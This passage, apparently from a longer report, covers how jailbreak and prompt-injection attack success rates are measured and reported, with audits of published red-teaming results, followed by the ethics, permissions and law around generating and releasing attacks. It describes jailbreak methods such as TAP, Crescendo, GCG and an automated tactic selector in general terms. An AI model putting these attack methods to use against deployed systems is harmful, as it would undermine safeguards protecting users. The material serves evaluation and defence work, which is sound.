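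Stopping at the first success also distorts the success rate per attempt, because harder goals use up more attempts and so count for more when attempts are pooled. Suppose an attacker can send up to ten messages to get each of two passwords. It gets one password with its second message and fails to get the other with all ten. The pooled rate is one success in 12 attempts, or 8%. If each message has a 50% chance of getting the first password and no chance of getting the second, the average success rate over the two goals is 25%. A tester who stops early should instead report the share of goals achieved within the attempt limit.

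### Comparisons with unequal budgets

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG against Llama 2 13B. Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target chooses its words, such as temperature (higher values make the choice more random). They tried 49 combinations of settings and took eight replies from each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps to produce a string of tokens, but then got only one reply.

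As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They suggest testing 392 of the intermediate strings that GCG produced, so that both methods get the same number of replies. The methods would still use different amounts of computation, because GCG calculates gradients at every step.

To measure how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every combination of them. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the ASR within 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to work but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. This moved the target from something like the bottom row of the table above towards the top row. For the smaller Llama 2 7B,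 the ASR for a single reply also rose with temperature.

Chouldechova and colleagues' other case is a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu, Liu and colleagues. Against Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of goals with about 50 tries per goal, while most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison also included a baseline of plain requests, with only one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of them.

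That result shows that a baseline needs the same budget as the attack, but I wouldn't conclude that the jailbreaks added almost nothing. The two figures come from different judges, the target should answer some of the 160 requests anyway, and a judge's false positives add up over 50 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a stricter test of repetition, because none of their 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B in a single try. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software, a judge that scored usefulness counted a success on half of the requests. After informally reading the replies, a team member put the figure at about 42%, which suggests that repetition alone can raise an ASR from 0% to 40% or more. A new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same settings and budget.

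The budget can also decide which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that puts the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rewrites it, both against Vicuna 7B:

| Budget | Story (% of goals) | Rewriting (% of goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32, with one reply | 64, with five searches of up to five rounds |
| Revised | 66, with five replies | 16, with one search of up to five rounds |

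The revised budget gives both methods up to five replies per goal, but rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies can't explain the whole change. The story's results also fit the earlier point that some goals are harder than others. If each attempt had a 32% chance of success on every goal, five replies would have succeeded on 85% of goals instead of 66%.

### Confidence intervals when attempts share a goal

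The most familiar 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It fails when an attack almost never or almost always works. After no successes on 50 goals, for example, it runs from 0% to 0%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval for this reason. Its two ends are the values of p that solve:

(ASR − p)² = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / N

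N is the number of independent results. For 0 successes in 50, the interval runs from 0% to 7%.

Like duplicate prompts, repeated attempts on one goal make the confidence interval too narrow if the tester treats them as independent. Suppose a tester makes 25 attempts on each of 20 passwords, and 50 of the 500 attempts succeed. With N = 500, the interval is 8% to 13%. But if all 50 successes came from two passwords that the assistant always reveals, the test has produced only 20 independent results, two of them successes, and the interval is 3% to 30%.

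Most tests fall between these extremes. A rough correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per goal and ρ measures how similar the results for one goal are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.3, the 500 attempts give about as much information as 61 independent ones. Five attempts on each of 100 passwords would give as much as about 227. For a precise rate per attempt, adding goals therefore helps more than adding attempts per goal. But measuring success within 25 attempts still requires 25 attempts on each goal.

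Resampling the goals avoids having to estimate ρ. A program draws 20 passwords at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts on each one, and calculates the ASR. It does this 1,000 times or more and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the test found no successes, every resample gives 0%, so the Wilson interval for the number of goals is the better choice.

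When two attacks pursue the same goals, a tester should compare them goal by goal. Suppose attack A obtains 20 of 50 passwords and attack B obtains 15. If A alone obtained seven of the passwords and B alone obtained two, only those nine distinguish the attacks. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the gap between 40% and 30% is weak evidence that A is better.

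### Randomness in the attacker, the target and the judge

A confidence interval calculated from one run accounts for the choice of goals but not for variation in ASR between runs on the same goals. In a repeat run, the attacker may write different prompts, the target may reply differently to the same prompt, and the judge may score the same reply differently. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2 occasionally gave different replies to the same prompt under settings that should have made it always choose the most likely word, possibly because they had split the model across several processors.

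In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo against five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%. The ASR didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from inconsistency in the judge's verdicts. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's ASR was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at 1.0.

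Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict overstates the attack success rate, and they recommend requiring more than five harmful verdicts in a row. I think this changes what the rate measures, because a reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, even if it really is harmful. Averaging several verdicts or setting the judge's temperature to zero would remove most of the noise without making the criterion stricter, but neither would correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

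They also ran each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. For most combinations, the ASR varied by up to 20 points between seeds, and for one it varied by 50. With only ten test prompts, each one is worth ten points, so the ASR would probably vary less with a larger set. The attacks' ranking stayed the same throughout, which suggests that large differences can be detected despite this noise.

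To see where the variation comes from, a tester needs three kinds of repetition:

- Run the whole attack again with a new seed, at least three times.
- Send the finished prompts to the target again.
- Have the judge score the same replies again.

Only repeated complete runs of an attack show how much luck affected its success rate. A tester should report the average and range of those runs, since picking the best one favors lucky results.

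### Auditing the Llama Scout assessment

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that chooses and runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's case study, published in May 2026, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals. It used TAP, Crescendo and a relative of TAP called Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), in combination with four ways of disguising the request and a no-disguise option. It ran 674 attacks and reported an ASR of 85%.

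The paper's own figures don't support that number. It lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so the ASR is 59.5% of attacks, or 62.5% with the partial successes. The 85% comes from 573 "findings", and the scores show how the difference arose:

| Judge's score | Attacks | Counted as a finding? | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 421 | Yes | Jailbreak or partial success |
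| 0.3 to 0.5 | 152 | Yes | Refusal |
| Below 0.3 | 101 | No | Refusal |

The top row equals the jailbreaks plus the partial successes, and the other two rows add up to 253. So the 85% almost certainly includes 152 attacks that the paper elsewhere counts as refusals.

The rates for the three methods, 96% for TAP and 100% for both Crescendo and GAP, are also inconsistent with the 85%, because a weighted average of them can't be below 96%. The three rates may be shares of goals on which at least one attack succeeded, while the 85% is a share of attacks.

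The methods also used different numbers of trials, averaging 25.4 per goal for TAP, 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for GAP. Dheekonda and colleagues take TAP's higher number as a sign that the target resisted it more. But TAP can send several revisions of a prompt in each round, so it may use more trials even against a weak target. The unit is also unclear, but "per goal" probably means per attack, which would fit the overall average of 11.5 trials. If each method had pursued all 68 goals, the per-goal averages would add up to about 2,950 trials, far fewer than the 7,727 reported.

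The paper also reports an 80% success rate against Llama Scout with no disguise and concludes that the model has fundamental gaps in its safety training. But in those attacks, TAP, Crescendo or GAP still rewrote the request. Testing how Llama Scout handles plain requests would have required sending the 68 requests unchanged, with a similar number of tries.

The results show that Llama Scout has serious weaknesses, if the judge was mostly right. If the agent tried each of the 15 combinations of method and disguise at most once per goal, the 401 jailbreaks must cover at least 27 of the 68 goals. The same model, Kimi K2, was both attacker and judge, so a person should check a sample of the 401 before anyone relies on them. The figures can't show which method is best or whether Llama Scout is safer than another model. The margin of error for the 59.5% success rate is about 4 percentage points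 if all 674 attacks were independent, and about 12 if attacks on the same goal always had the same result.

### Attempt counts in system cards

Some developers now report how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by product, number of attempts and use of safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

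The two rates without safeguards also show that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If 17.8% of attempts had succeeded in every scenario, practically all scenarios would have had a successful attack well before the 200th attempt, but in about a fifth, all 200 failed. Results for intermediate budgets are also useful because they show how quickly the ASR rises. If the 78.6% of scenarios with a successful attack were all equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the ASR would already be about 73% by the tenth attempt, and a limit on repeated attempts would help only if it were very strict.

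Reporting the number of attempts without saying whether the success rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios leaves much more room for error. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the June system card for Claude Fable 5 shows 0.41% "adaptive-attack success" against the model in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are shares of scenarios, attacks on Fable 5 failed in almost every scenario. If they are shares of attempts and all scenarios were equally hard, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios for Fable 5 and 99% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 does better on either reading, but the two readings would lead a developer to very different conclusions about whether to let it read untrusted code.

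Anthropic's newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and again has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses a different unit, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture. That share was 1.09%, which isn't the chance that a user who keeps trying will get one. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable without a common set of goals and budget.

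### A reporting checklist

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing records of individual attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without these records, they often couldn't correct a faulty comparison. Readers can also use the records to calculate a different rate from the one in the paper. The checklist below uses the earlier password test, in which 12 of 100 messages succeeded and revealed 6 of 20 passwords. The other results in the checklist are invented.

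| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity | Share of passwords revealed within five messages |
| The goals and how the tester chose them | 20 random passwords, each in its own version of the assistant; none removed after testing |
| The criterion and the judge | The full password appears in a reply; a program checks, and a person reads the remaining replies for hints |
| The judge's error rates | Measured on a labelled sample for each target and attack |
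| The target | Exact model version, standing instructions, temperature and safeguards |
| The attacker | Exact model version, method, instructions, knowledge of the target and number of refusals |
| The budget and stopping rule | Five messages per password, with no early stop; also the number of calls to other models and the total cost |
| The rate, with its unit | 30% of goals; 12% of attempts |
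| The rate at smaller budgets | 10% of goals after one message, 20% after three |
| A baseline with the same budget | The plain request, sent five times, revealed 5% of passwords |
| The margin of error | 95% interval for the share of goals: 15% to 52% |
| Complete repeat runs | Two further runs revealed 25% and 40% of passwords |
| Records | Every verdict, labelled by goal, attempt and run |

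## Ethical arguments, permission to test and release of attacks

Complete records let readers recalculate an attack success rate (ASR), but they contain working attacks and the harmful replies those attacks produced. Testers must therefore decide whether to create this material, whose permission they need and who may see the results.

### Finding failures before users do

The main ethical argument for generating attacks is that someone will eventually find the weaknesses in a widely used model, and it is better if the developer finds them first. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained on attacks from GPT-Red, failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark.

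However, GPT-Red came too late to protect some users. It could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, including GPT-5.5 and earlier models that people were already using. The argument therefore works best when a developer runs the attacker before release and is willing to delay the release if the results are bad. A developer who finds a serious failure and releases the model anyway knows more about the risk but hasn't made its users any safer.

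### Sparing people from disturbing material

Human testers have to think up abusive requests and read the model's responses. The clearest evidence that such work can harm people comes from content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't prove that the job caused these conditions, and moderators see photographs and videos of real violence, whereas most testers of language models read text. But Ahmad and colleagues list exposure to distressing material among the drawbacks of external testing at OpenAI.

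An attacker model writes most of the attacks that people would otherwise have to write, and a judge model can also spare them much of the work of reading the replies. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the bank Capital One in which a system made 10,000 attacks in 10 to 12 hours and a safety classifier scored every reply. A person reading one reply a minute would have needed about 167 hours to read them all.

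People still have to check an automatic judge's decisions. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the research team labelled 2,370 replies and the data-labelling company Labelbox labelled another 4,272. They labelled only replies that the judge had accepted, so they had to read the worst of the material.

This selection can make the work more disturbing even when it involves less reading. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, a reviewer who reads the 474 replies that the judge counted as successes sees 180 harmful ones, while a random sample of 474 replies from the same test would contain about nine. So a developer can't assume that automation protects its staff. It should limit how long anyone spends on this work and let people decline particular subjects, and the same rules should cover workers at outside labelling companies. Testing with a harmless goal, such as getting the model to reveal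 a dummy password, avoids the problem.

### Whether the work helps attackers more

One argument against generating attacks is that a good attacker model is also useful to criminals. Zymet and colleagues' system shows how little it can take to build one. It uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. A small neural network, the selector, learns which combinations tend to work and passes them to an ordinary attacker model, whose weights stay the same. Against Llama 3 70B, the selector's combinations succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for random combinations.

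The selector's training also carried over to another model. After training against Llama 3 70B, it succeeded in 55.5% of attempts against Mistral 7B, compared with 56.7% for a selector trained on Mistral itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The selector trained on Mistral succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama, compared with 45.0% for the one trained on Llama. A criminal could therefore practise on a downloaded model, where no provider would notice, and then attack a different one. But all three targets were open models, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work on a commercial service.

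Defenders of the research reply that criminals can do this already. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the same techniques are available to attackers. If researchers stopped, the weaknesses would remain and fewer people would be trying to fix them. This reply is good when the ingredients are public and cheap, as they were at Capital One, but less convincing for GPT-Red, which took far more computing power than most criminals could obtain.

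Who gains more from a published attack depends largely on whether anyone can repair the target. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it and replace it for every user at once. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model, so an attack on Llama 3 remains useful for as long as people run Llama 3. Attackers also need only one weakness while developers have to deal with many, but developers can train on thousands of attacks and see much more of what happens inside the target. GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red shows how much these advantages can help a defender. A small company that builds products on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, and may have to rely on filters or wait for the provider.

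The tests also produce harmful text. In Zymet and colleagues' most successful run, the classifier judged 5,673 replies unsafe. Most such replies probably add little to what a search engine would find, but a few could contain dangerous details that are hard to get elsewhere. A tester can reduce this risk by cutting each reply off after a few lines. Those lines often show that the target complied, but they don't show whether the full answer would have been accurate or useful.

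### Choosing what to release

Testers have four main options once the test is over:

| Release | What outsiders can do | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Rerun the attacks, check the replies and build on the attacker | Nothing, once someone has copied the files |
| Published method and results, withheld prompts | Rebuild the attacker and, if the verdicts are public, check the calculations | The particular attacks that worked |
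| Attacker's weights for approved researchers only | Run new searches if approved; otherwise train a similar attacker | The time and money needed for training |
| Private use with a published method | Try to reproduce the training, if they can afford it | The trained attacker and its attacks |

Zymet and colleagues recommend sharing attack data only with verified safety researchers and checking a person's institutional affiliation before giving them trained weights. Restricting the weights of their own system would provide little protection. The smallest version of the selector has 2,201 weights, and a full run, including the attacker, target and judge, took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, or $140 to $240 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Someone with the paper and the public data could train a replacement within a day or so. The affiliation check could also exclude capable people who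 work alone, as many contest participants do.

OpenAI went further and kept GPT-Red for internal use, which it says stops adversaries from getting the malicious capabilities it deliberately trained into the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the company considers the model too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI announced GPT-Red and described how it was trained, so "hid" is misleading. The company also benefits commercially, since competitors can't use GPT-Red to improve their own models, but that doesn't make the safety reason false. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training, so withholding the weights makes it harder for attackers to get a similar model.

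The cost of reproducing an attacker is therefore a better guide to whether to release it than how alarming it sounds. That cost will fall as computing gets cheaper and open models improve, so a developer should review the decision from time to time. Individual prompts need a separate decision, because a prompt that still works against a product can do harm as soon as someone reads it, even if a simple attacker wrote it.

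### What outsiders lose when they can't rerun a test

If an attacker is private, outsiders have to trust the attack success rate (ASR) its owner reports. They can't check a sample of the judge's verdicts or test whether the attacker would do equally well against a competitor's model. They also can't tell whether a lower rate next year comes from a safer model or from changes to the attacker. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human contestants, only OpenAI has the records needed to determine what the 84% and the 13% count. By contrast, readers could find the error in the Llama Scout assessment because the paper includes the underlying counts.

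Some of this loss is avoidable. A developer can publish the verdict on every attempt without publishing the attacks or the replies. It can let an independent group inspect a random sample of the full records. It could also run its private attacker on other developers' models, with their permission, and report the results in the same form.

OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with versions of its models with some guardrails removed, so that the institute could test the safeguards. A similar arrangement could let the institute check GPT-Red's results. But it would give access to only one government body, on terms agreed with the company, and most researchers have to use ordinary accounts.

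### Permission from providers

The terms of service for an ordinary account often prohibit the behaviour a test requires. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others ruled out activities such as jailbreaking. Providers could close a researcher's account or sue. A generated test may need permission from several companies, because the attacker, target and judge models can each come from a different provider.

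Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the one case they describe in detail, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The suspensions came without warning or refunds, and the costs quickly reached hundreds of dollars. They withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their evidence, gathered through informal discussions with colleagues, shows that suspensions happened but not how often, and it leaves out people who were too worried about their accounts to start such research.

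Suspensions can affect research results too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported in March 2026 that submitting harmful queries often led to suspended accounts. It tested only open models for this reason and because providers change or withdraw commercial models without notice. It also raised the concern that interrupted runs would bias the results. If a tester sends 100 requests in order of increasing severity and loses the account after 60, the results cover only the milder requests, and the attack success rate could be too high or too low for the full set. Sending the requests in random order would avoid this particular bias, but the tester would still have fewer results.

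### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules. Companies might otherwise sue under at least two US laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if the company does.

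In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, report weaknesses promptly and avoid disrupting services or harming users. If they came across someone else's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because it would depend on what they had done, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. This works well for legal protection, but technical protection is harder because a provider has to decide whether to block an account while the harmful requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help researchers without connections at the provider, as long as the provider didn't choose only a few friendly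 partners.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Campaigners also asked for a DMCA exemption for research on generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from providers' control of their platforms, not from the DMCA. If that is right, changing providers' terms and account rules would help researchers more than changing copyright law. The suspensions reported in 2026 suggest that the account rules still need improvement.

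A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments provide that protection when a test might produce illegal content.

### Tests on live systems

Permission matters more when a test can affect other people. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine in OpenAI's office changed real prices and cancelled another customer's order. An outside researcher who did that to a stranger would break the rules Longpre and colleagues propose. A safer test would use the tester's own second account, an item set aside for the test and a written agreement with the machine's operator about how to undo the changes.

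After the test, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result. Its announcement named the three goals GPT-Red had achieved, which was enough to show the problem was serious. In general, a tester should tell both the company that runs the product and the developer of the model inside it, since either may be able to fix the problem.

Researchers usually keep a weakness confidential for 90 days after reporting it, a practice from conventional software security. This period may need to be longer for a model if the fix requires retraining. An attack may also work on several models, as the transfer between Llama and Mistral shows, so the tester may have to inform several developers and agree with them on one publication date. If a developer doesn't respond, the tester can still warn the public about the type of weakness without publishing a working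 attack.

### Illegal images

Some material is illegal to create even for a test, and good intentions are not a general defence. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that this has either prevented companies from testing whether their models can produce such images or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't properly check whether their safeguards worked.

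In November 2025, the government proposed a way for approved organisations to run these tests. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. The proposal is now part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and has advanced as follows:

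| Step | Position |
|---|---|
| Parliament passes the law | Done; DWF, a law firm, gives 29 April 2026 as the date of Royal Assent |
| Ministers gain the power to create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Ministers make regulations containing the defence | Required; both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft |
| The Secretary of State authorises a particular tester | Required before that tester can use the defence |

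The second step gives ministers the power to make regulations, but it doesn't itself permit anyone to run a test. A developer could still be prosecuted if it generated these images without first confirming that regulations are in force and obtaining its own authorisation. The regulations can set conditions, charge fees and create fines for testers who break the rules. They can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without a person's consent.

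The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose, not at AI developers in general. The testing defence can extend to this offence, which would allow an authorised tester to possess and examine such a generator.

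A prompt can be illegal even if the generator blocks it. For example, requesting a fake intimate image of an adult is one of the offences that the new defence can cover. Automated attacks are particularly risky because an attacker model may drift into a prohibited subject and send the request before anyone notices. The tester needs a filter between the attacker model and the image generator, and the program should stop the whole run if the filter finds a prohibited request. Laws differ between countries, so the tester also needs legal advice for each country where staff, servers or labellers are based.

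A developer without authorisation can still test some of the safeguards with a harmless substitute. For example, it could add pictures of an invented company logo to the list of prohibited images and have the attacker try to obtain one. This would show whether the attacker can get past the filters in general, but not whether the model can produce abuse images or whether the real filter would recognise them.

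### Decisions to record

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The "attack surface" is every place where an attacker could reach the system, and "persistence" means keeping access or influence after the first success. The table matches each decision to the closest phase. None of the phases specifically covers storing attacks or protecting the people who read them, so a team that uses the phases to plan its work should add both.

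| Stage | Decision to record | Closest OWASP phase |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The purpose of the test, and why a harmless goal wouldn't be enough | Planning |
| | Written permission from the providers of the attacker, target and judge, and from the operator of any live system | Planning |
| | Subjects the attacker must never request, and the filter that enforces this | Planning |
| | Information about the target that the tester may collect | Reconnaissance |
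| | Systems, accounts and data that the test may touch | Attack surface mapping |
| During testing and storage | The person who can stop the test, and the events that require it | Exploitation |
| | Changes that could remain in a live system, and how to undo them | Persistence |
| | The storage location, the people with access and the deletion date | None |
| | Limits on reading time, and each reviewer's right to decline a subject | None |
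| Before release | The people an attack could harm, and the cost of reproducing the attacker | Impact assessment |
| | The companies to notify, and the agreed publication date | Reporting |
| | The material for the public, for approved researchers and for nobody outside the team | Reporting |
| | The result of a new test after the repair | Remediation |
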